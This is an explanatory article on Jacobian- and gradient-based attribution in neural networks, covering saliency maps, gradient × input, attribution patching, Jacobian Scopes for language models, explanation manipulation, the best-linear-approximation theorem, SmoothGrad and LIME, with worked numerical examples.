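# Jacobian attribution in neural networks: the best local linear approximation and exact linear decompositions

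## Gradients, Jacobians and the attribution of a prediction

A neural network computes one list of numbers from another, for instance a score for each of a thousand classes from the pixels of an image. An attribution gives each input (a pixel, a feature, a token of text) a score for how much one prediction depends on it or how much it contributes to that prediction. Many attribution methods start from the network's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, which describes how each output changes when each input changes slightly. Other methods rewrite the network's computation for one set of input values as a linear map that reproduces the output exactly. Both approaches produce a matrix with a number for every pair of input and output, and the two matrices are sometimes the same but often differ.

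Researchers used derivatives to explain models in medical diagnosis, ecology and mutagenicity prediction before they explained image classifiers this way, according to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017). In each case, the model maps inputs x = (x₁, …, xₙ) to outputs f(x) = (f₁(x), …, fₘ(x)). A classifier's outputs are usually logits, unnormalized scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

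Tokens are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount, so the derivatives of a language model are taken with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a function from a sequence of embeddings to a final hidden state y, a vector that a fixed matrix W maps to one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

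The network's weights stay constant throughout, and only x varies. Training instead holds the data constant and differentiates with respect to the weights. The same procedure also yields the derivative with respect to x, which is the starting point for attribution. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that training seldom needs this derivative.

### From the partial derivative to the Jacobian

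The partial derivative ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which output j changes as input i changes, with the other inputs held fixed. The n partial derivatives of output j form its gradient, ∇fⱼ(x). Stacking the gradients of all m outputs as rows gives the m × n Jacobian J(x). Row j describes how output j depends on all the inputs, and column i describes how input i affects all the outputs. If the inputs change by a small vector v, the outputs change by approximately J(x)v.

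For a linear function f(x) = Ax, the Jacobian is A at every x, so the linear approximation is exact. For a nonlinear function, the Jacobian generally varies with x, so the same classifier can have quite different Jacobians for two photographs of the same dog.

Networks consist of layers, and the chain rule says that the Jacobian of a composition is the product of the Jacobians of its parts, each taken at the values that actually reach that part. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies an activation function to each resulting number. Its Jacobian is DW, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the activation function at each unit. For L such layers

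J(x) = D_L W_L ⋯ D₂W₂ D₁W₁,

with the last layer on the left. The weights are the same for every input. All the dependence on x sits in the slopes.

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) works this through for a network with one input and two hidden layers of two units each. At x = 0.5, the two units of the first layer have derivatives of 0.740 and −0.238 with respect to the input. The first unit of the second layer weights their outputs by 0.8 and −0.4, so its weighted sum changes at a rate of 0.8 × 0.740 + (−0.4) × (−0.238) = 0.687. Multiplying this by the slope of the activation function at that point, about 0.676, gives the unit's derivative with respect to the input, 0.464. The calculation for a deep network repeats this step with larger matrices.

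### One backward pass, one row

To compute a gradient, we start with a row vector u that has one entry per output. We multiply it by the last layer's Jacobian, then multiply the result by the Jacobian of the layer before, and so on down to the input, which gives uJ(x). Each step multiplies a vector by a matrix, which takes far less computation than multiplying two of the layers' Jacobians together. If u has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere, uJ(x) is row j of the Jacobian, the gradient of output j with respect to every input.

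This is reverse-mode automatic differentiation, of which backpropagation is a special case, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes. According to *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018), evaluating the function and running one reverse sweep takes at most about four times as many operations as evaluating the function alone. This bound does not depend on the number of inputs. The drawback is higher memory use, since the sweep needs the intermediate values from the forward pass.

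Computing the full Jacobian of a network with n inputs and m outputs takes m backward passes, one for each row. Forward mode multiplies from the right instead and produces one column per pass, so it takes n passes. For a single output, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) compares one reverse pass with n forward passes. An image classifier with 150,528 inputs (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) and 1,000 classes would need 1,000 backward passes or 150,528 forward passes for its full Jacobian.

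Most attribution methods avoid computing the full Jacobian because they need only one row, or one combination of rows. Setting u to 1 for one class, −1 for another and 0 elsewhere gives the gradient of the difference between the two logits in a single backward pass. Liu and colleagues do something similar in language models, where the full Jacobian of the final hidden state with respect to one token's embedding would take one pass per coordinate of the hidden state. They choose one direction in the hidden space, such as the row of W for a particular next word, and a single backward pass then gives the gradients for every token in the context.

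### The nonlinear parts of a network

The most common activation function in the theory of attribution is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its slope is 1 where z is positive and 0 where z is negative. At zero it has no derivative, so software picks a value by convention. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) writes a ReLU network as weight matrices alternating with diagonal matrices of ones and zeros, with a one for each active unit. If these on/off patterns are fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it computes an affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant.

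A linear region is a set of inputs that share the same pattern of active units. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) describes the region around an input as an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit, so the region is convex. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) collects several definitions of the term, some of which merge neighbouring patterns that compute the same affine function. The definition by active units is the convenient one for attribution, because one forward pass at x is enough to find the pattern.

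A single ReLU unit is enough to illustrate a good deal of what follows:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1), at the input (2, 1).

The sum inside is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the unit is active and the output is 2. The gradient is (2, −1) here and wherever else 2x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1. Where 2x₁ − x₂ is less than 1, the output and the gradient are both zero.

Smooth activation functions have no such regions, since their slope changes continuously. The sigmoid, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0 to 1. SiLU and GELU, both common in language models, resemble a ReLU with its corner rounded off. Each multiplies z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. For SiLU the factor is sigmoid(z), and for GELU it is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

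In a gate the two roles go to different numbers. One carries a value and the other determines how much of the value gets through. The SwiGLU layers of many current language models multiply one linear function of the layer's input by the SiLU of another. The second small unit is a stripped-down gate:

f(a, b) = a·sigmoid(b), at the input a = 2, b = 1.

Since sigmoid(1) = 0.731, the output is 1.462. The derivative with respect to a is the gate, 0.731. The derivative with respect to b is a·sigmoid(b)·(1 − sigmoid(b)) = 2 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.393, so the gradient is (0.731, 0.393). Raising a from 2 to 2.1 adds 0.0731 to the output, exactly the change the derivative gives, because the unit is linear in a when b is fixed. Raising b from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.0384, while the derivative gives 0.0393.

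Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add two more components. One is attention, which moves information between tokens. At each position it computes a weighted sum of value vectors, Σₛ αₛvₛ, where s runs over the tokens available to that position. Each value vₛ is a linear function of the vector xₛ at token s. The weights αₛ are a softmax of scaled products of queries and keys, which are also linear functions of the input, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the whole operation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)·V, where d_k is the dimension of a key vector. A change in xₛ therefore affects the output both through the value vₛ and through the weights.

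RMSNorm, the other component, controls the size of the vectors. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Without those constants, (3, 4), whose root mean square is 3.54, becomes (0.849, 1.131), and (6, 8) becomes the same vector. Every output coordinate depends on every input coordinate, because the divisor is computed from all of them.

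Gates, attention and RMSNorm each multiply a linear function of their input by a second factor that also depends on the input (a sigmoid, an attention weight and one over the root mean square, respectively). The Jacobian includes the derivatives of both factors. Exact linear maps of transformers depend on treating the second factor as a constant.

### What would change the output, and what the output consists of

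A person who asks which inputs mattered for a prediction may be asking about sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, or about contribution, which is how much of the output's value comes from an input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* states that a gradient addresses only sensitivity. The paper's sensitivity scores are squared partial derivatives, which add up to the squared length of the gradient, a measure of how steeply the output varies around x, and not to f(x). *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) applies the same distinction to the current literature. It classes plain gradients as measures of local sensitivity and separates them from methods that divide a prediction into additive contributions, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and SHAP.

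The units make the difference hard to miss. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, observe that a sensitivity comes in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution comes in units of output. In a model that predicts rainfall from temperature, the first would be in millimetres per degree and the second in millimetres. Adding up the sensitivities to a temperature and to a wind speed gives a number without meaning, whereas contributions from both can sensibly add up to the forecast. (Mamalakis and colleagues reserve the word "attribution" for contributions. In the wider usage, any score per input is an attribution, sensitivities included.)

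In a purely linear model, the same coefficients determine both the output's sensitivity to each input and each input's contribution to the output. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the output at the input (1, 10) is 8. The gradient is (3, 0.5), and it gives the effect of a change of any size, not just a small one. Multiplying each coefficient by its input gives contributions of 3 and 5, which add up to the output. The output is more sensitive to x₁, but x₂ contributes more to it. These rankings don't conflict, since both follow from the coefficients and the input. Each contribution is also the change in output caused by setting that input to zero, so the output falls by 5 when x₂ is set to zero. If the model also had a constant term, that term would belong to no input, and the contributions would add up to the difference between the output and its value at the all-zero input.

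*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) illustrates this with a linear classifier of digit images. The gradient of a class score is the list of weights for that class, so it is the same for every image. Multiplying each input value by its partial derivative, a method known as gradient × input, gives an attribution specific to the image. For an image of a 3, nearly all the digit's pixels contribute positively to the score for class "3". The products add up to the class score, a property called completeness.

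Much attribution research tries to keep this convenience for nonlinear models. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) review the common methods and find that every one linearizes something, whether the whole network, part of it, or only the way the scores add up. They think this is because people easily understand sparse linear models, and they leave open whether any reasonable method must work this way. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) applies the linear recipe directly to a deep network, approximating a pixel's contribution to the output as the output's sensitivity to that pixel times the pixel's value.

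In a nonlinear network, however, the two questions can have different answers. Mamalakis and colleagues give the example of sin(x₁) + cos(x₂), which equals 1 at the origin. Its gradient there is (1, 0), so only x₁ has any local effect, but the whole output comes from cos(x₂).

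## How a Jacobian is turned into an attribution

### Gradient magnitude

The simplest attribution uses the partial derivatives themselves as scores. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a two-class prediction at x₀ as the gradient ∇p(x₀), where p(x) is the model's probability for the positive class. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in the corresponding feature raises or lowers the probability, and the absolute value shows how strongly.

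One of their examples is a nearest-neighbour classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. The classifier outputs only a label, which has no useful derivative, so they fitted a smooth classifier to its decisions and differentiated that. In the resulting vectors, petal size distinguishes both of the other species from versicolor, but in opposite directions, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single importance score for the whole dataset couldn't show this difference.

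*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to a deep image classifier. Near a given image, it approximates the score of class c by a linear function of the pixels I, wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of the score at that image. A pixel's attribution is the absolute value of w at that pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image is in colour. Plotted as an image, these attributions form a saliency map, where high values mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the class score.

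Simonyan and colleagues expected those pixels to lie on the object, and they used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only on class labels, without object positions. This is some evidence that the maps highlight relevant parts of an image. It is weaker evidence that the maps show what the network relies on, because a classifier can also use the background.

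### Gradient × input

Gradient magnitude ignores the value of the input. Gradient × input includes it by giving input i the score xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ, which in a linear model is exactly the input's contribution. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* applies the same calculation to a deep image classifier and shows that it can fail badly.

The classifier labelled a photograph "fireboat" with probability 0.999961, but the gradient × input scores for that probability added up to only 0.000046. The highlighted pixels included an area below a bridge that had no obvious connection to the boat. When the researchers darkened the photograph in steps, the probability stayed almost flat down to about 20% of the original brightness and then fell steeply, so the gradient at full brightness was tiny. The function min(x, 5) has the same problem at x = 8.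 The output is 5 and the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

The scores can also add up to too much. For the gated unit a·sigmoid(b) at a = 2, b = 1, where the output is 1.462, gradient × input gives

- for a: 2 × 0.731 = 1.462
- for b: 1 × 0.393 = 0.393

The total is 1.855, which exceeds the output by 0.393. The unit is linear in a, so the score for a equals the entire output, and the score for b is the excess. For the plain product f(a, b) = ab, both scores equal ab, so their sum is twice the output. Transformers multiply input-dependent quantities in every gate and attention layer, so there is no reason to expect gradient × input to be complete for them.

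Gradient × input scores also depend on which input value counts as zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that make the same predictions for handwritten digits. One receives pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other receives the same values shifted to run from −1 to 0. Their gradients are identical, but their gradient × input scores differ. A pixel at full intensity has the value 1 in the first encoding and 0 in the second, so its score in the second is zero regardless of the gradient.

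### Attribution patching

Both methods so far apply to a network's inputs, but the same calculation works for any activation inside it. To learn what an activation does, researchers can run the network on two prompts, copy the activation from the second run into the first, and recompute everything that follows. The change in the output is the effect of that intervention. This procedure, called activation patching, requires a new run for every activation they test.

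Attribution patching estimates the same effect from the gradient. If the activation has the value h in the first run and h′ in the second, then

f(h′) − f(h) ≈ ∇f(h) · (h′ − h).

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. These three passes yield an estimate for every activation in the network, so researchers can screen very many activations and run actual interventions only on the most promising.

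The estimate is good when the output is close to linear between h and h′. In the gated unit, the estimate is exact when a changes from 2 to any other value. When b changes from 1 to 5, the estimate is 4 × 0.393 = 1.573, but the output rises by only 0.525, because the gate is already mostly open and can't go above 1.

Gradient × input is the special case in which the replacement value is zero, with the sign reversed. It estimates how much the output would fall if we set one input to zero. In the gated unit, setting a to zero lowers the output by 1.462, as estimated. Setting b to zero leaves the gate half open and lowers the output by 0.462, a little more than the estimated 0.393. The true effects add up to 1.924, which exceeds the output by even more than the sum of the estimates does. Both interventions remove some of the same output, so adding their effects counts that part twice. This overlap,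 rather than the linear approximation, causes the excess.

### Logits or probabilities

All these scores depend on which output we differentiate. Baehrens and colleagues used the probability of a class, while Simonyan and colleagues used its logit. The two gradients are related by

∇pᵢ = pᵢ(∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ is its probability. The gradient of a probability compares the logit of one class with the average over all classes. It also shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1.

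This accounts for much of the fireboat result. The gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), is ∇p divided by p(1 − p). For that photograph, p(1 − p) is about 0.000039, so gradient × input adds up to about 1.2 on the log-odds scale, instead of 0.000046 on the probability scale. This is still far less than the log-odds of the prediction, which are about 10.2.

In a related experiment, Simonyan and colleagues generated images that maximize the output for a class. They preferred to maximize the logit, which is the score of that class alone, because a probability can also be raised by lowering the scores of the other classes. A third option is the difference between two logits, which suits a narrower question, such as why the network scored "fireboat" above "ferry".

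### One score per token

In a language model, the gradient of a logit has thousands of entries for each token, one per coordinate of the embedding. Jacobian Scopes, the method of Liu and colleagues, reduces them to a single number. Let xₜ be the embedding of token t, y the final hidden state, Jₜ the Jacobian of y with respect to xₜ, and v a direction in the space of hidden states. Then

influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖,

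the length of the row vector vᵀJₜ. If the embedding moves by a small vector δ, then vᵀy changes by approximately vᵀJₜδ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖vᵀJₜ‖ times the length of δ, and it reaches that value when δ points along the row vector. The influence is thus the largest effect, to first order, that a change of a given length can have.

A length is never negative, so the score doesn't show whether a token supports a prediction or opposes it. It also refers to the most effective direction in embedding space, and moving an embedding a short way in that direction will rarely produce the embedding of another token. (The version of gradient × input that Liu and colleagues use for comparison is also a length. They multiply each coordinate by its derivative and take the norm of the result instead of the sum, so these scores don't add up to the logit even in a linear model.)

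The choice of v determines what the scores explain. In the first variant, Semantic Scope, v is the row of W for a particular next token, so vᵀy is that token's logit. In one example, LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, predicts a person's politics. Semantic Scope traces the prediction "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

### Attributing a whole distribution

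Often there is no single output to explain. A translation model may have several good options for the next word, and a score for only one of them leaves out the rest.

One way to avoid choosing an output is to compute the singular vectors of the Jacobian. The first right singular vector is the unit vector in input space that changes the outputs most. The first left singular vector is the direction in which the outputs then move, and the first singular value is the size of that change. Suppose two outputs have the gradients (3, 0) and (4, 5). Increasing either input alone by a small amount ε moves the outputs by a distance of 5ε. A change of the same length that increases both inputs equally moves them by 6.71ε, the most possible for that length. Singular vectors therefore show which combinations of inputs act together, which a separate score for each input can miss.

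They also give every output direction equal weight. In a language model, a large movement of the hidden state may barely affect the probabilities, while a small movement in another direction may change them a lot. A better measure would be the change in the probabilities themselves, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where p is the original distribution and q is the distribution after the change.

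The gradient of the KL divergence between the original output distribution p and the perturbed distribution q can't be used for attribution, because it is zero for every token at the unperturbed input. The divergence is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the unperturbed input is a minimum. The derivative with respect to the jth logit of q is qⱼ − pⱼ, which is also zero when q = p. For a vocabulary of two words with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, raising the first logit by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.00097, and raising it by 0.2 gives 0.0038. Doubling the change roughly quadruples the divergence because the first nonzero term in its Taylor expansion is quadratic.

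For a small change δ in the embedding of token t, Liu and colleagues obtain

KL ≈ ½ δᵀJₜᵀFJₜδ, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the distribution shifts for each change in the hidden state. A second-order formula would normally require the network's second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Here the chain rule multiplies them by the first derivative of the KL divergence with respect to y, which is zero, so they drop out and the Jacobian alone gives the exact quadratic term.

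Averaged over all directions of δ, this term is proportional to Σₖ λₖ‖uₖᵀJₜ‖², where uₖ and λₖ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of F. Fisher Scope, the second variant, keeps only the direction with the largest eigenvalue and sets v = u₁, so it still needs only one backward pass. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, that eigenvalue makes up on average about 37% of the sum of the eigenvalues, but Liu and colleagues found that adding up to 255 more directions improved their ablation results only slightly.

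Temperature Scope, the third variant, measures each token's influence on the model's confidence. The logits are Wy, so lengthening y without changing its direction multiplies them all by the same constant and sharpens the distribution. With v = y/‖y‖, a token's influence is the length of the gradient of ‖y‖. Liu and colleagues recommend the method when the model is continuing a series of numbers. In one case the prediction was spread over about 20 neighbouring values, and Semantic Scope highlighted only the inputs that raised the logit of the correct value.

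They show that, as long as the direction of y is fixed, ranking tokens by the Temperature Scope score is the same as ranking them by their effect on the entropy of the distribution. Changing a token usually changes the direction too, and the score omits that part of the effect. In models that end with RMSNorm, every y would have the same length if the norm had no learned constants, and the score would be zero for every token. In these models, Temperature Scope therefore measures variation that those constants introduce.

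### Adding the same function to every logit

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) object that the gradient of a logit is partly arbitrary. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, because the common factor e^g(x) cancels in the division. But it also adds ∇g(x) to each logit's gradient, and g can be any differentiable function.

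For example, suppose a classifier has the logits z₁ = 2x₁ and z₂ = x₂. Adding 5x₂ to both logits changes the gradient of z₁ from (2, 0) to (2, 5). The second input now appears to matter more than the first for class 1, although the classifier's probabilities are unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could produce such a pair of models by chance. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a deliberately altered version of the image classifier VGG19. Heatmaps based on its logits highlight the upper left corner of the image, largely regardless of the class, while heatmaps based on its probabilities are the same as the original model's.

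One response is to differentiate a quantity in which g cancels, such as a probability, the log-odds or a difference between logits. In the example, z₁ − z₂ has the gradient (2, −1) before and after the addition. The three Jacobian Scopes also differ in whether such an addition affects them. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the logits equally, and it changes the row that Semantic Scope uses. Fisher Scope is unaffected because diag(p) − ppᵀ maps a constant vector to zero, which leaves the matrix F the same. Temperature Scope doesn't use W at all.

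This change also does not affect the gradient of the training loss, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that a different change can distort it. Adding a wave of height 0.001 to the loss hardly changes its value, but can change the gradient by any amount if the wave is rapid enough. The gradient correctly describes the new function at that point, but only over a distance much shorter than one wavelength.

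Although logit gradients can be arbitrary, those of ordinary networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also acts as an implicit model of what images of a class look like, so its gradient points towards more typical images. They tested this on small colour photographs by training some networks to match the data distribution more closely and one to match it less closely. Gradients from the better-matched networks worked better for identifying pixels that could be removed without harming accuracy. They worked better even when the pixels were removed from the input to an ordinary network and the comparison was with that network's own gradients. The result supports their hypothesis and counts against reading a logit gradient as a description of how a particular network tells classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients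 where possible.

### Directions that no data take

Choosing a better output doesn't help with the second objection. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) starts from the common assumption that real data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Most arrays of pixels, for instance, look nothing like a photograph. The network's behaviour on the data determines its gradient along this surface but not perpendicular to it, and nearly all of the input space's dimensions are perpendicular to the surface.

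For any classifier with bounded derivatives, one can prove that there is another that gives the same outputs on all the data and has almost any desired gradients. If the data lie on a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional input space, and the gradients are suitably scaled, the mean squared difference between the new gradient and the desired one is at most d/D, because D − d components can be set freely and only the other d can be wrong. For images with 150,528 inputs on a surface of 1,000 dimensions, the bound would be about 0.0066.

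Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 × income. It can then add 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score, which is zero for every real applicant. The weights for gender, income and taxes become 0.9, 400.1 and −1000, so gender now looks negligible, although every decision is unchanged. Gradient × input has the same problem, for an applicant with an income of 1 gets scores of 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes. These add up to the original 0.1, so completeness does not prevent this kind of manipulation.

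Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers to keep their outputs while producing saliency maps shaped like the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the maps closely resembled the target across the test images.

Their remedy is to project the gradient onto the surface of the data and discard the rest. For the bank, the projected weights are about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, the same for both the honest and the manipulated model. For images the surface is unknown, so they estimate it in two ways. One method fits a plane through the nearest training images. The other trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and takes the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian of its reconstructing half. For a dataset of small colour photographs this took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe the task as challenging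 for larger images. An adversary who knows about the projection can train against it, though with much less success in their tests.

The manipulated gradient is still a correct derivative. If someone entered a higher income and left the taxes unchanged, the bank's score would jump. An auditor who wants to know how the bank treats its applicants should use the projected gradient, because it includes only changes that real applicants could show. The full gradient is more useful for studying false or malicious inputs, which needn't lie on the surface.

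## Why the Jacobian is called the best linear approximation

### Only one matrix fits the definition

A function f is differentiable at x if there is a matrix M such that

f(x + h) = f(x) + Mh + r(h), with ‖r(h)‖/‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0.

Here h is a change to the input, and the remainder r(h) is the true output after the change minus the output that the linear map predicts. The remainder has to shrink faster than h. If it only had to go to zero, every choice of M would work for a continuous function. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the slope 2 leaves a remainder of h², which is 1% of h at h = 0.01 and 0.1% at h = 0.001. The slope 2.1 leaves h² − 0.1h, which also goes to zero, but its size approaches 10% of h as h gets smaller.

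Suppose two matrices, M and A, both fit the definition, with remainders r and s. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (M − A)h = s(h) − r(h). Let h = tu, where u is a unit vector and t is a positive number, and divide by t. The left side becomes (M − A)u, which doesn't depend on t, while the right side goes to zero as t does. So (M − A)u = 0 for every direction u, and the two matrices are equal. If u points along the axis of input i, dividing the definition's equation by t in the same way shows that column i of M holds the partial derivatives with respect to that input, so M is the Jacobian J.

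### No other linear map does better close to x

The Jacobian J is the best linear approximation to f near x in the sense that it has the smallest worst-case error. For any matrix A, let E_A(ε) be the largest value of ‖f(x + h) − f(x) − Ah‖ over all changes h of length at most ε. If A differs from J, then E_A(ε) is larger than E_J(ε) for every sufficiently small ε.

To prove this, let δ be the greatest length that J − A gives to any unit vector, and let u be a unit vector for which it does so. Since the matrices differ, δ is positive. By the definition of the derivative, there is a radius ε₀ within which ‖r(h)‖ ≤ (δ/3)‖h‖. For any ε up to ε₀:

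- The error of J is at most δε/3.
- The error of A at h = εu is ‖(J − A)εu + r(εu)‖, which is at least δε − δε/3 = 2δε/3.

The worst-case error of A is thus at least twice that of J. Replacing the third with a smaller fraction gives a larger factor, but on a smaller ball. Changing the constant f(x) doesn't help A either, because the error at h = 0 would then stay the same no matter how small the ball is.

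### No radius, and no guarantee at a kink

The radius ε₀ depends on A and shrinks as A approaches J, so no single radius works for every A. For example, the derivative of sin(x) at 0 is 1. A slope of 1 has a smaller worst-case error than a slope of 0.9 on balls with a radius of up to about 0.57, but a larger error on all larger balls. Compared with a slope of 0.99, it has the smaller error only up to a radius of about 0.18.

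The derivative may also be the best linear approximation only over a distance too short to be of interest, as with the low, rapid wave that Srinivas and Fleuret add to the training loss. For x + 0.001·sin(10,000x), the tangent at 0 has a slope of 11, so it gives 0.11 at x = 0.01, while the function's value there is 0.0095. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about a limit. Finding a radius within which the approximation is accurate requires a bound on the curvature, which is how fast the Jacobian changes with the input.

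The definition fails at a ReLU kink. For ReLU at 0, a line of slope m has an error of |1 − m| times the size of the change on the right and |m| times its size on the left, and no m makes both zero. A slope of ½ gives the smallest worst-case error, which is half the size of the change, whatever that size is. Even when partial derivatives exist at a kink, they may not give a good linear approximation. For example, a small ReLU network can compute min(|x₁|, |x₂|), whose partial derivatives at the origin are both 0, but increasing both inputs from 0 to t raises the output by t.

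An input rarely lies exactly on a kink, but it may lie close to one. At the input 0.1, ReLU has the derivative 1, and the tangent is exact for changes of up to 0.1. For changes of up to 1, the inputs range from −0.9 to 1.1. At −0.9 the tangent predicts −0.9, but the true output is 0. Of all lines through the same point, the one with a slope of 0.55 has the smallest worst error over this range, 0.45, which is half the tangent's.

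### Gaussian noise and the average gradient

A worst-case measure considers only the single most damaging change. To measure the average error instead, we need a probability distribution over changes. The usual choice is Gaussian noise ξ with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each coordinate, independently. For one output, the least-squares fit minimizes

E[(f(x + ξ) − c − w·ξ)²]

over the constant c and the slopes w. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives E[ξ f(x + ξ)] = c·E[ξ] + E[ξξᵀ]w. The noise has mean zero and covariance σ²I, so the right side is σ²w, and

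w = E[ξ f(x + ξ)]/σ².

The constant has dropped out, so w is the same whether or not the fit has to pass through f(x).

Stein's lemma, a result from probability theory, turns this expression into an average of gradients. In one dimension, the density φ of the noise satisfies φ′(t) = −tφ(t)/σ². Substituting for tφ(t) and integrating by parts gives

E[ξ f(x + ξ)] = −σ² ∫ f(x + t)φ′(t) dt = σ² ∫ f′(x + t)φ(t) dt = σ² E[f′(x + ξ)].

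The boundary terms vanish because φ decays much faster than the output of an ordinary network grows. With many inputs, the same step applies to each coordinate, so the least-squares slope is the gradient averaged over the noise, w = E[∇f(x + ξ)].

For ReLU at 0.1 with σ = 1, the gradient is 1 when 0.1 + ξ is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds −0.1, about 0.54. The fitted line is 0.451 + 0.540ξ, and its mean squared error is 0.090, compared with 0.425 for the tangent. But at ξ = 0 the tangent gives the correct output of 0.1, while the fitted line is too high by 0.351. With σ = 0.05 the fitted slope is 0.977, and it approaches the Jacobian as σ shrinks further.

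The equality between the average gradient and the least-squares slope is specific to Gaussian noise. If the input to ReLU is 0.1 plus a change drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the average gradient is 0.55, but the least-squares slope is about 0.575.

### SmoothGrad and LIME

In practice, researchers averaged noisy gradients before anyone justified the average as a linear fit. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, were looking for a way to clean up saliency maps, which often highlight scattered pixels with no visible relation to the object. They moved an image of a gazelle a short distance in a random direction, so short that the first and last images look identical to a person. The network classified every image on the way correctly, but the partial derivatives for one pixel fluctuated strongly. Their remedy was to add Gaussian noise to the image n times, compute the gradient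 each time and average the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + ξₖ).

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, which by Stein's lemma estimates the least-squares slope. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. They judged about 200 images by eye and found the averaged maps more coherent than plain gradients. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that such judgements are prone to confirmation bias, since a person can see the object but not what the network used. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to clean up its maps, leaves open whether the noise in them reflects real features of the model.

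Averaging replaces the effect of very small changes with the effect of larger ones. It doesn't make the gradient more accurate, because the gradient at x was already correct. The average is also the exact gradient at x of a different function, E[f(x + ξ)], which is the network's output blurred by the noise. Zhou, Wang and Ma (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, analyse SmoothGrad as this kind of blur, a convolution, and note that users choose the noise's standard deviation, σ, by hand or by a rule of thumb. The choice matters because even a small σ can move an image far from the original when it has many inputs. With 150,528 inputs and σ = 0.1, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39 from the original image.

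LIME, another widely used method, needs no gradients. It runs the network on many altered versions of the input and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The standard form alters the input by switching some features off. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a variant, C-LIME, that adds Gaussian noise instead and weights all samples equally. They prove that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected result, Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)), where a is the noisy input and Σ is the covariance of the noise. When Σ = σ²I, this is the formula for w above.

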